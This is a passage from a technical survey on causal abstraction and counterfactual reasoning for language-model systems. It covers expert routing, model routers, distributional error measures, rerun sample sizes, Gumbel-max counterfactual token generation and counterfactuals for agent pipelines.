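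Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, avoided the mismatch between texts by swapping routing between two runs on the same text. One was a normal run of OLMoE. The other simulated storing the KV cache with four bits per number, which made the model less accurate and changed which experts ran. The table gives the extra loss in nats for each combination.

| | Experts from the normal run | Experts from the compressed run |
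|---|---|---|
| Normal computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Compressed computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

The changed routing added 0.0175 to the loss in the compressed run but only 0.0092 in the normal run. It accounted for 23% of the total damage in this repetition and an average of 31% over five others. The effect of a routing decision depends on the computation around it, so a high-level model that assigns it one fixed effect would be wrong for at least one of the two runs.

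### Does an expert have one describable role?

A layer that runs eight of its 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections. A high-level model has to merge most of them, and the obvious way is to give experts roles such as "medicine" or "code". In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether experts have such roles. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into many, often interpretable features. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

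If each expert had one role, its 20 features would fall into a single group. They fell into 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 16.6 for features picked at random. Experts are therefore somewhat specialized, but their roles are mixed. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Longer descriptions that list several roles work better. Using them, a language model predicted whether an expert would run on new text with F1 scores of 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B. Always predicting "yes" would score 0.26, and predictions from a list of the expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.34 and 0.30, respectively.

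These results concern when an expert runs, not what it does to its input. An expert could perform the same operation on program code and on spices. But if it performs different operations, the value "expert 17 ran" groups together cases with different effects, and forcing the expert to run has no single predictable result. A better high-level variable might combine the expert with the kind of input, or describe a path through several layers, as in the experiments by Athmaram and colleagues.

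### Routers that choose among whole models

Many companies use a router to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. For a question Q, this system has two mechanisms:

R = router(Q)

A = model_R(Q, U)

R is the chosen model, A is the answer, and U is the model's random draws. The routing decision R is a much more convenient causal variable than the choice of experts. It has only a few values, each standing for a complete mechanism, and an experimenter can set R to each value by sending the same question to each model. As with a model's choice of a word, no gradient passes through the decision.

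Company logs contain only the chosen model's answer to each question. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* therefore compares routing to assigning patients to a treatment, where nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Benchmarks fill this gap by running every model on every question. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which does so for 33 models and 21 datasets, found that the models have complementary strengths, so the choice of model matters, but that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), replacing the router's mechanism with a constant rule made almost no difference. Always picking the mid-priced model matched the success rate of the best of four routers on three benchmarks and came within 0.003 on the fourth.

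For an agent, separate records of each model are not enough, because switching models mid-run changes what the next model has to work with. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) studied such switches in coding agents built on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Gonuguntla restarted recorded runs at 30% or 70% of their length and continued them with either the other model or, as a control, the same one.

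After an early switch to the larger model, 74% of runs diverged from the original run at the next command, compared with 35% of controls. For switches to the smaller model, 77% diverged, compared with 6% of controls. Five switches changed whether the agent solved its task, while none of the 359 control runs did. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the actual result was a success.

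The agents solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, and the five changed outcomes came from only three tasks, so these results are too sparse to estimate how often switching helps. The evidence about the agents' commands is stronger, and it shows that late switches altered the remaining commands less than early ones did, in both directions. A high-level model of such an agent needs a separate routing variable for each step, because "switch to the larger model" has a different effect at step 5 than at step 30.

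## What does causal abstraction mean when components are sampled at random?

Some of Gonuguntla's control runs diverged from the original at the next command, even though the same model continued them. A researcher who compared only single outputs would mistake such differences for effects of an intervention.

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory, so its central equation compares two definite states, one from each causal model. A pipeline whose components are sampled at random can reach a different state each time it runs on the same input, so its side of the equation has no single value.

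### Comparing distributions instead of outputs

The usual solution is to compare probabilities. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, require that for every allowed intervention i

τ(P_L under i) = P_H under ω(i)

P_L under i is the low-level system's interventional distribution, the distribution of outcomes over many fresh runs with intervention i. P_H is the high-level model's distribution. Applying τ means translating each outcome into its high-level value and adding up the probabilities of outcomes that share a value. Suppose the payer in the invoice system responds to an approval with "Paid" in 50% of runs, "Payment sent" in 30%, "On hold" in 15% and "Held for review" in 5%. The translated distribution is 80% payment and 20% hold, and the high-level model has to predict the same percentages.

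If the match is imperfect, the experimenter needs a distance between the two distributions. A simple one is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all outcomes y

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the high-level model predicts payment in 90% of runs and the true figure is 80%, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The abstraction error combines these distances over all allowed interventions:

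worst-case error = max over i of TV(τ(P_L under i), P_H under ω(i))

average error = Σ q(i) · TV(τ(P_L under i), P_H under ω(i))

Here q(i) is the weight the experimenter gives to intervention i. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) gives a general formula that covers both versions and allows other distances. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses the worst case and defines a separate error for each level of Pearl's hierarchy. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compares individual values for deterministic models and distributions for random ones.

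The comparison can be limited to part of what the system does. Xia and Bareinboim define consistency separately for each causal question, so a high-level model can be a valid abstraction for some questions but not others.

### Choosing a distance

Total variation treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose that in 80% of runs the shop's help page says refunds take five days, and the high-level model predicts "five days" every time. The total variation distance is 0.2 whether the remaining answers are six days or fifty. Beckers and colleagues instead average a distance between individual outcomes, which the researcher chooses to suit the application. Measured in days, the average error is 0.2 if the remaining answers are six days and 9 if they are fifty. They also propose counting only serious errors, such as those of at least ten days, which gives error rates of 0% and 20%.

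Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that researchers who had just invented a high-level variable would have to decide how much it matters. They add that researchers who know exactly what they need the model for can test it on that task directly. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, doesn't require researchers to weigh the variables. With it, the total error of several successive simplifications is at most the sum of their separate errors.

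They explain the Jensen–Shannon distance with a two-player game. The first player picks an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to run the real system or draw a result from the high-level model. The second player sees the intervention and the result, and states the probability that the result came from the real system. The more probability the second player gives to the correct source, the higher the score. The best possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the distance is its square root. In principle, experimenters could measure the error of a pipeline's high-level model this way, using only complete runs.

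Total variation (TV) similarly determines the second player's best possible success rate, (1 + TV)/2, if the player simply guesses "real" or "model". If the payer pays in 80% of runs and the model always predicts payment, the total variation distance is 0.2, so the best possible success rate is 60%. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.33 in this case. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the model's is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs. This divergence is therefore a poor choice for testing deterministic high-level models of random systems.

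### The ceiling on accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy needs a different interpretation when components are random, because a deterministic high-level model may be unable to reach 100%. In the capital-cities example, suppose the reader answers "Ottawa" with probability 0.8 and "Canberra" with probability 0.2 after a swap. A deterministic high-level model has to predict one answer for this swap, so it can match at most 80% of runs. The maximum accuracy for a whole test is the probability of each swap's most likely answer, averaged over the swaps.

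Two independent runs agree even less often. Both answer "Ottawa" with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and "Canberra" with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time.

| Probabilities of the possible answers | Ceiling for a fixed prediction | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60% | 46% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

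Accuracy can therefore be higher for the worse description. A high-level model that gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2 matches the system's output distribution exactly, so its total variation distance is zero. If the experimenter draws a fresh prediction from it for each test, its accuracy is only 68%. A model that always predicts "Ottawa" has an accuracy of 80%, although its distance is 0.2.

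The highest achievable accuracy falls quickly if a prediction has to match several random variables at once. If five components each choose independently between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the best fixed prediction gets all five right in only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of runs.

So a score of 72% leaves much unexplained if the ceiling is 100%, but almost nothing if it is 75%. An experimenter can estimate the ceiling by repeating each swap and recording how often the most common answer occurs. With few repetitions, this estimate is too high. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one makes up 62% of ten runs on average.

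One way to restore a ceiling of 100% is to predict only the most common answer for each swap, but then an answer with a probability of 51% counts the same as one with 99%. Another is to make every language model pick its most likely next token. That replaces the mechanism of every model call, so the results apply to a different system from the one people use.

### How many reruns a test needs

To estimate a probability p to within ±ε with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs about

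n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε²

independent runs. For p = 0.8 and a precision of 5 percentage points, that is 246 runs. For p = 0.5, the hardest case, it is 385.

Testing many interventions takes more runs for each one, because every extra estimate is another chance of a large error. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, deal with this in an audit of an image generator. They ask, for example, how the apparent gender of people in portraits of "a lawyer" changes with the guidance scale, which controls how closely images follow the prompt. Their error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any outcome measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving it for the number of runs gives

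N = ln(2K/α) / (2ε²)

N is the number of runs per setting, K is the number of settings, and α is the accepted chance that at least one of the K estimates is off by more than ε. The table uses α = 0.05.

| Precision | One probability near 0.5, approximate formula | One intervention, Hoeffding | Each of 20 interventions, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 185 | 335 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 738 | 1,337 |
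| ±1 point | 9,604 | 18,445 | 33,424 |

At a precision of 5 points, 20 interventions take 26,740 complete runs.

Too few reruns also make a correct high-level model look wrong. If the true probability and the model's prediction are both 0.8, the total variation distance measured over 50 runs still averages about 0.045. The largest of 20 such distances is typically about 0.12, so a worst-case error of that size would not be evidence against the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore compare their measured distances with a reference they obtain by resampling their data.

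### Random models of deterministic systems

A high-level model may need probabilities even if nothing in the real system is random. Suppose a short program replaces the payer and pays only if the message contains "is approved". The checker is also deterministic. It writes "The invoice is approved" for 80% of the invoices it approves and "I see no reason not to approve this invoice" for the rest. A high-level model that includes only the verdict doesn't distinguish between the two wordings, so at best it can predict payment with probability 0.8 for an approved invoice.

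Rahman and colleagues point out the same effect in image generation. Their high-level model reduces each intermediate image to a score for one feature, but two images with the same score can develop into different portraits.

According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), such a model needs two sets of probabilities for the low-level values, one for when the high-level value arises naturally and one for when someone sets it. The two sets can differ. For example, if an experimenter writes every approval as "The invoice is approved", the program pays every time instead of in 80% of cases. Beckers and colleagues similarly point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't superheat one corner and freeze the rest, so a model of room temperature can give that possibility little weight.

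An experimenter who swaps messages between runs also has to make this choice. The earlier payer pays with probability 0.9 after the plain wording and 0.5 after the hedged one, and 80% of approvals use the plain wording. Reusing one recorded approval in every rerun gives a payment rate of 0.9 or 0.5, depending on its wording, while drawing a new approval from the checker for each rerun gives 0.82.

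The measures also differ in how they treat this variation. Rischel and Weichwald mix the wordings before comparing distributions, so a high-level model that predicts 0.82 has no error for this intervention. Beckers and colleagues average the errors for the separate wordings, so only their measure reflects the difference between the wordings' effects. If a wrong outcome counts as an error of 1, the same model has an error of at least 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.128.

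Rerunning the same input helps separate the two kinds of randomness. If a payer samples its decision and pays approved invoices with probability 0.8, two runs on the same invoice give the same decision 68% of the time. The deterministic program also pays 80% of approved invoices, but it makes the same decision on every rerun. Adding a variable for the wording would raise the ceiling on accuracy from 80% to 100% for the program, but no variable available before the draw can raise it for the sampled payer.

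### When tuned probabilities hide a mismatch

Beckers and Halpern argue that matching distributions can make an unwarranted abstraction appear to hold. Suppose the company's code sends each verdict at random to one of two payers. The first pays approved invoices and holds rejected ones. The second is misconfigured and does the reverse. If each payer receives half the verdicts, the company pays 50% of invoices whatever the checker decides. A high-level model in which the verdict has no effect on payment then matches the actual payment distribution under every intervention on the verdict, although each payer's action depends entirely on the verdict. If the first payer's share rises to 70%, the payment rate becomes 70% after approval and 30% after rejection. The same model still predicts 50%, so its error is 0.2 in both cases.

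Their own example, with two unrelated models and a single starting condition, is more extreme. They explain that a high-level model can be arbitrary in any state that the allowed interventions and starting conditions never reach. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when learning alignment maps from data without interventions. For bell-shaped data centred on zero, reversing every sign in a map produces another map that fits equally well. A perfect match to such data therefore doesn't guarantee correct predictions about interventions.

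As a remedy, Beckers and Halpern propose the uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution of the low-level noise, some distribution of the high-level noise makes the two models match. They prove that this is equivalent to having one fixed translation of noise settings under which the deterministic parts of the models agree in every case. The high-level model in which the verdict has no effect fails this test. If all verdicts go to the first payer, payment follows the verdict, and the high-level model cannot reproduce that with any choice of probabilities.

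The 2019 error measure also detects this case because it pairs low-level noise settings with high-level ones and keeps the same pairing for all interventions. A pairing that works after approval fails after rejection, so the error is at least 0.5. This result seems to contradict a proposition by Beckers and colleagues that the error is zero whenever the distributions match.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) rejects the requirement that models agree under every distribution. It treats probabilities as basic parts of a causal model rather than something added to deterministic equations, so a transformation that ignores them makes no sense in this framework. This view fits language models well, since the probabilities they assign to words are a large part of what defines them.

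Lorenz and Tull reply differently in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (February 2026). They treat each mechanism as a channel, which gives a probability distribution over outputs for every setting of its inputs. They treat no variable as fundamentally hidden. Each variable is either an input, in which case the two models must agree for all its values, or one that someone could intervene on. They conclude that the objection about tuning the probabilities of root variables (those without causes in the model) does not apply to their framework. They add that an abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions it covers.

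In the invoice example, if the choice of payer is an input, the test reveals the mismatch, because the models have to agree for each payer separately. But if the choice is an ordinary variable that the high-level model drops, and nobody intervenes on it, the misleading model still passes. The reply therefore works only if the experimenter includes the source of randomness in the test. This is easy for a router whose choices the code records and can override, but harder for the random draws inside a model available only through a text API.

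Felekis and colleagues take a middle position and require agreement over a limited set of plausible noise distributions. The misleading model's worst error is 0.1 if the first payer's share can vary between 40% and 60%, and 0.5 if it can vary between 0% and 100%. Their learning method assumes additive noise and a linear alignment map, which don't suit text. But an experimenter can apply the same idea to a pipeline by repeating the test with different routing shares, sampling temperatures and mixes of input.

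## What would a particular run have produced if one thing had been different?

Suppose that on Tuesday the checker wrote "I see no reason not to approve this invoice" and the payer put the invoice on hold. The company wants to know whether the payer would have paid if the checker had written "The invoice is approved". In the earlier example, that wording leads to payment in 90% of fresh runs. But the hold gives some information about the random draws in Tuesday's run. A rerun replaces those draws with new ones, so it doesn't answer the company's question.

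Researchers often call reruns counterfactuals. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a method for auditing agents' reasoning, replaces one reasoning step and calls the new answer counterfactual, although the agent resamples every later step. In Pearl's scheme, this is an intervention rather than a counterfactual. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes what usually happens after an action from what would have happened in a particular episode.

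The standard calculation has three steps. Abduction infers the hidden noise from what happened, action makes the change, and prediction computes the result with the same noise. The light-bulb example followed these steps by keeping Tuesday's coin tosses and removing a bulb. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that abduction is unnecessary in a system without hidden noise, where the counterfactual and the intervention give the same answer. So if every component is deterministic, rerunning the system with the change is enough.

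### Same odds, opposite answers

The light-bulb calculation worked because the equations specified how each coin toss affected the room. A language model gives only the probability of each possible next word, and many different equations fit the same probabilities.

Suppose two payers each toss a fair coin that nobody else sees to decide whether to pay. The steady payer pays on heads and holds the payment on tails. The contrary payer does the same after a polite message, but after a curt one it pays on tails and holds the payment on heads.

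| Coin | Steady payer, either message | Contrary payer, polite message | Contrary payer, curt message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Pays | Pays | Holds |
| Tails | Holds | Holds | Pays |

Both payers pay half of all invoices after either kind of message. Suppose a polite message arrived and the payer paid, so the coin came up heads. If the message had been curt, the steady payer would still have paid, but the contrary payer would have held the invoice. We can't tell the two payers apart from any number of runs, because each run combines one toss with one message. Statisticians call the probability of such a counterfactual non-identifiable. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives a similar example in which two models have identical distributions, but one gives a counterfactual a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.

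Outcome distributions can still narrow the range of answers. The payer on Tuesday holds 50% of invoices after the hedged wording and 10% after the plain wording. So 50% of noise settings lead to a hold after the hedged wording, and at most 10% of all settings lead to a hold after both wordings. The remaining 40% to 50% would have led to payment after the plain wording. The probability that the plain wording would have changed Tuesday's hold to a payment is therefore between 80% and 100%, and more reruns can't narrow that range.

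This limits what a test of causal abstraction can establish. If a high-level model describes the steady payer but the real payer is contrary, the two agree on the distribution of payments under every intervention on the message. The high-level model still incorrectly predicts what each individual run would have produced with a different message.

### Reusing the noise behind each word

Two groups independently proposed the same way to supply the missing equations: Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max construction. At each position in the text, every token t in the vocabulary gets a score

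score of t = log p_t + g_t

and the model writes the token with the highest score. Here p_t is the token's probability and g_t is a random number drawn separately for each token from the Gumbel distribution. To draw one, take a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and compute −log(−log u). Logits can replace the log-probabilities, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

The construction selects token t with probability exactly p_t, so it doesn't change the model's output distribution. It also determines which token it would select if the probabilities changed and the noise stayed the same.

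Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model writes A. A change to the prompt would lower A's probability to 0.3. A won the original draw because

g_A − g_B > log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

and with the new prompt it wins only if

g_A − g_B > log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

The difference between two Gumbel numbers exceeds −0.41 in 60% of draws and 0.85 in 30%. We know it exceeded −0.41, so the probability that it also exceeded 0.85 is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The model would therefore have kept A with probability 0.5, while a fresh draw would produce A with probability 0.3.

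If the system recorded its noise, the counterfactual has a single definite outcome. With g_A = 0.9 and g_B = 0.4, the difference is 0.5, so the outcome is A with the old prompt and B with the new one. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every position and regenerate the noise from it, which takes almost no extra memory. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough if the altered text leaves a different number of tokens to generate, because the random draws then no longer match their original positions.

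Ravfogel and colleagues infer possible noise values for texts whose noise nobody recorded. For each position, they draw a winning score for the token that appeared, then lower scores for all other tokens. Subtracting the logits from these scores gives a set of noise values that would have produced the observed text. Repeating the procedure gives other possible sets, so the result is a distribution of counterfactual texts. Their method also covers changes to the model itself, such as an edit to its weights.

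### Counterfactual stability

Both groups chose this construction for a property that Oberst and Sontag (2019) defined in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Suppose a system produced outcome i, and a change takes the probabilities of i and some other outcome j from p_i and p_j to p′_i and p′_j. Counterfactual stability requires that

if p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j, then j cannot replace i

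So an outcome can switch only to one whose probability the change multiplied by a larger factor. If the prompt had raised A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, A's factor would be 1.17 and B's 0.75, and the model would certainly still have written A. Stability also rules out the contrary payer. Its probabilities are the same after both messages, so all factors are 1 and the outcome cannot change.

The usual way to sample a token lacks this property. It lists the tokens in a fixed order, gives each an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, and selects the token whose interval contains a random number. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the number is 0.65, which selects B. A new prompt changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. B's interval now runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the same number selects C, even though B's probability grew by a larger factor than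 C's. If B came first in the list, any number that selected it under the old prompt would also select it under the new one. The counterfactual therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary.

### What replayed texts look like

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island, then asked how the story would have continued if the captain had been called Maeve. When they reran the model with new random noise, the text diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but then the wording and the plot changed. Lyra lost the treasure and ended alone, while Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" before "ship" changed only the last few words.

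They also replaced one random token in each of many answers to ordinary chat questions. Across 4,000 altered answers per setting, the text after the replacement stayed closer to the original with reused noise than in a rerun, for both models tested. The vocabulary-order sampler gave intermediate results. Reusing the noise still kept the text closer when the model drew only from its most likely tokens, as many services do, although this restriction removes the guarantee of stability.

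Another experiment looked for bias in the records of 114 fictional people that Llama 3 8B had generated. The median income was the same for men and women. When the researchers changed a person's sex and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Reruns could also reveal an average effect, but they can't show the change for each individual. That part of the result depends on the Gumbel assumption.

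Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences with the original noise. A perfectly precise edit would have left the continuations unchanged, but they differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance. Other techniques, such as steering a model's activations, were less precise.

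For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Some also changed other details. One original described Bernard le Gendre founding the museum in Paris in 1308, while its counterfactual described Pope Hadrian founding it in Rome in 1108.

If an edit left every probability unchanged, reusing the same noise would reproduce the text exactly under any sampling rule, not only one that uses Gumbel noise. A different text therefore proves that some probabilities changed, which is evidence that the edit had side effects. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because it depends on the sampling rule, and because one changed word early on can alter everything after it.

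### Is the noise part of the model?

Beckers objects that the noise is an added assumption. People who use a language model treat it as a set of probabilities, which don't determine what the same noise would have produced with another prompt. On a real computer, the random numbers come from a deterministic program that does determine this, but taking that program literally leads to absurd distinctions. If the generator's seed depends on the time, "What if the prompt had been different?" and "What if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?" have unrelated answers. The Gumbel-max approach avoids this by replacing the sampler, but this requires assuming that a language model with a new sampler is still the same model.

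The Gumbel-max construction also imposes more than stability. Beckers discusses a case with three outcomes, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The system produces B. The change makes B impossible and gives A a probability of 0.4 and C a probability of 0.6. Given that the system produced B, Gumbel-max instead gives A a probability of 0.35 and C a probability of 0.65 under the change. Stability doesn't require this shift towards C, and Beckers argues that observing B gives no reason for it.

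Beckers proposes to treat chance as basic. In a nondeterministic causal model, each variable has only a probability distribution for every setting of its direct causes. In a counterfactual, a variable keeps its actual value if its direct causes keep theirs, and every other variable is drawn again. Each new token in a language model depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt means drawing every token again. Beckers proves that the counterfactual distribution is then the same as that of a rerun. The counterfactual distribution can therefore be estimated by rerunning the model, even if it is available only through a text service.

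In a composite system, Beckers's rule can give a different answer from rerunning everything. Suppose a checker approved an invoice, a program turned the verdict into the fixed word "APPROVED", and the payer read it and paid. If a different checker had also approved the invoice, the payer would have read exactly the same text, so on Beckers's rule it would certainly have paid. Reusing the noise from the original run gives the same answer, while a full rerun might produce a hold.

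The two approaches give different answers as soon as the text differs slightly. Beckers gives the example of a system that picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probabilities, whichever of two inputs it receives. If it picked 1, stability implies that it would also have picked 1 with the other input, whereas on Beckers's rule all 1,000 numbers remain equally likely. A critic can object that adding a stray space to a prompt then turns a certain answer into a new random draw. Beckers holds that we can learn nothing from a run on one prompt about what chance would have produced on another.

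Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel choice with a theory of human decisions that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed score plus independent noise, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the choice among more than two options also has to match a language model's probabilities, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. But they acknowledge that accepting Thurstone's model is an appeal to precedent, and that other mechanisms are also stable. Chatzi and colleagues could defend the choice differently, because they build the Gumbel sampler into the system, which makes the noise part of the software that generates the text.

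Beckers's answer is that anyone who wants stability can have it without inventing noise. The idea is to make a fresh draw but allow only the original outcome and those whose probabilities grew by a larger factor. With two tokens, the approaches give these probabilities that A, which originally had a probability of 0.6, would have appeared again:

| A's probability after the change | Fresh draw | Fresh draw among stable outcomes | Gumbel-max |
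|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Restricting the draw can produce tokens with the wrong overall probabilities. In the third row, if the original token was A, the restricted draw gives A again with probability 0.3. If it was B, the rule doesn't allow a switch to A. Averaged over original runs, A appears with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, but real runs with the new prompt produce A with probability 0.3. Gumbel-max gives the correct probability, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the restricted draw can't describe what would have happened to each member of a large group of runs, although it can still be used to deliberately favor similar texts.

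Beckers thinks that the Gumbel method, too, is best understood as such a preference. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Gumbel Machine*. They infer noise from a student's essay as if a language model had written it, then reuse the noise to generate a version meant to earn a different score. A setting controls how strongly the noise pulls the text towards the original. On one collection of essays, similarity to the original was 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the best of three other methods, and the new texts also matched the intended score more often. Students don't choose words by sampling with Gumbel noise, so these results are evidence that the method produces useful examples, but not that it recovers what the student would have written.

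A bias towards similar outputs can also be unsuitable when someone wants to explain an output. They may look for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different result, and Beckers points out that the bias makes such changes harder to find.

### Keeping the meaning instead of the words

For agents, keeping the same token can reverse the meaning of an action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and hides by choosing option 2. Suppose we want to know what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the animal. A method that favours the original token makes the cautious agent face the lion. The meaning of "2" depends on the options offered, just as the meaning of "Yes, go ahead" depends on the question before it.

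Pona and colleagues add a variable for what the action means in its context, here "cautious" or "brave". Their method infers the noise behind the observed action's meaning, uses this noise to compute the probable meaning in the new scene, and then chooses among the actions with that meaning according to the model's usual probabilities.

The following numbers are invented. The agent is cautious with probability 0.6 in the bear scene and 0.3 in the lion scene. With Gumbel noise on the meaning, the calculation is the same as the earlier one for token A, so the agent would have stayed cautious with probability 0.5. The last step divides this 0.5 between the two cautious options in the lion scene.

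| Option | Bear scene | Lion scene | Counterfactual from the token | Counterfactual from the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face the bear (0.4) | Cautious (0.2) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Hide (0.4) | Face the lion (0.7) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Run away (0.2) | Cautious (0.1) | 0 | 0.17 |

Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, give the same distribution as an ordinary intervention. The method requires no access to the language model beyond sampling, but it needs many samples and a classifier or second model to assign the meanings.

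In one experiment, they steered GPT2-XL from writing male biographies towards female ones and treated the person's profession as the meaning to preserve. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% when they reused token noise. In another, they replaced the last token of a Reddit comment used as a prompt and tracked the emotion in the continuation. The emotion changed in 2% of cases with GPT2-XL and 5% with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 32% and 37% with reused token noise. When another language model chose the categories of meaning, the gaps were smaller but still large. With Llama, for example, the category changed in 41% of cases, compared with 67% with reused token noise.

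These tests measure how well the method preserves what the researchers asked it to preserve, with no true counterfactual for comparison. If steering towards female biographies makes the model less likely to write about surgeons, some surgeon biographies should change profession, so a low rate of change is not automatically better. The method also still needs the noise assumption, because the probabilities of "cautious" and "brave", like those of tokens, don't determine what an individual run would have produced. The improvement is in the choice of variable to hold steady.

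### From one model to a whole pipeline

In a pipeline, a changed prompt can also change what the outside world returns. Farzaneh and colleagues address this problem in their mobile-network agent, which turns an operator's request into commands, receives performance figures and writes a report. The operator asks what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

The two language-model steps use Gumbel sampling, so the system already has their noise. The network's noise is hidden and has to be inferred, a step called abduction. Farzaneh and colleagues do this by training a neural network on many simulated runs to infer which hidden conditions could have produced the recorded figures. They then generate new commands with the original noise, run them in the simulator under the inferred conditions, and generate the new report with the original report's noise.

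The true counterfactuals used for comparison came from rerunning the detailed simulation that stood in for the real network, with the new request and the original random seed. The table gives the average errors over 100 test cases.

| Method | Error in data rate | Error in delay | Judge's choice as closest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused and inferred noise, simplified simulator | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
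| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

With the inferred conditions, the simplified simulator was therefore more accurate about a past episode than a new run on the more realistic system. The new run started with different traffic and phone positions, which reduced accuracy more than the simulator's simplifications did.

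A single report doesn't show the uncertainty about the network's noise, so the method can also draw several possible sets of conditions and generate a report for each. It keeps reports that are good enough and not too similar to those already kept, and stops once the best one passes a threshold. Farzaneh and colleagues set these thresholds using cases with known counterfactuals. This guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the kept reports will include an acceptable one with a chosen probability. The guarantee requires true counterfactuals for similar cases, which can be obtained from a simulation but not from a live network.

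A model of the environment for this purpose must predict how the environment would respond to actions that nobody took. It must also separate conditions that the action could not have changed, such as where the phones were, from those it could have changed, such as the length of a queue. Finally, it needs a prior probability for each hidden condition, because several may fit the record. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this inference inherently underdetermined.

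For example, suppose a slow connection came either from heavy traffic, which a different scheduler would have relieved, or from a weak signal, which it would not. If both explain the recorded delay equally well, the delay is no evidence for one over the other, so the probability that the different scheduler would have helped equals the prior probability of heavy traffic. Given the same record, an engineer who thinks traffic is the cause in 90% of such cases will answer 0.9, and one who thinks the two causes are equally common will answer 0.5.

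Other environments vary in how much of this a researcher can supply. A coding agent's test command depends mostly on files, so anyone with the saved files can run it again. A customer's response to a different reply from the shop is much harder to model, because there is no simulator of that customer and no record of what they were thinking.

Farzaneh and colleagues study a single exchange, but longer runs raise a further problem. If a changed request makes an agent run one more test at step 4, its old step 5 becomes step 6. The modeller must then decide whether the recorded noise belongs to the step number or to the decision the agent was making, and the choice can change the counterfactual run.

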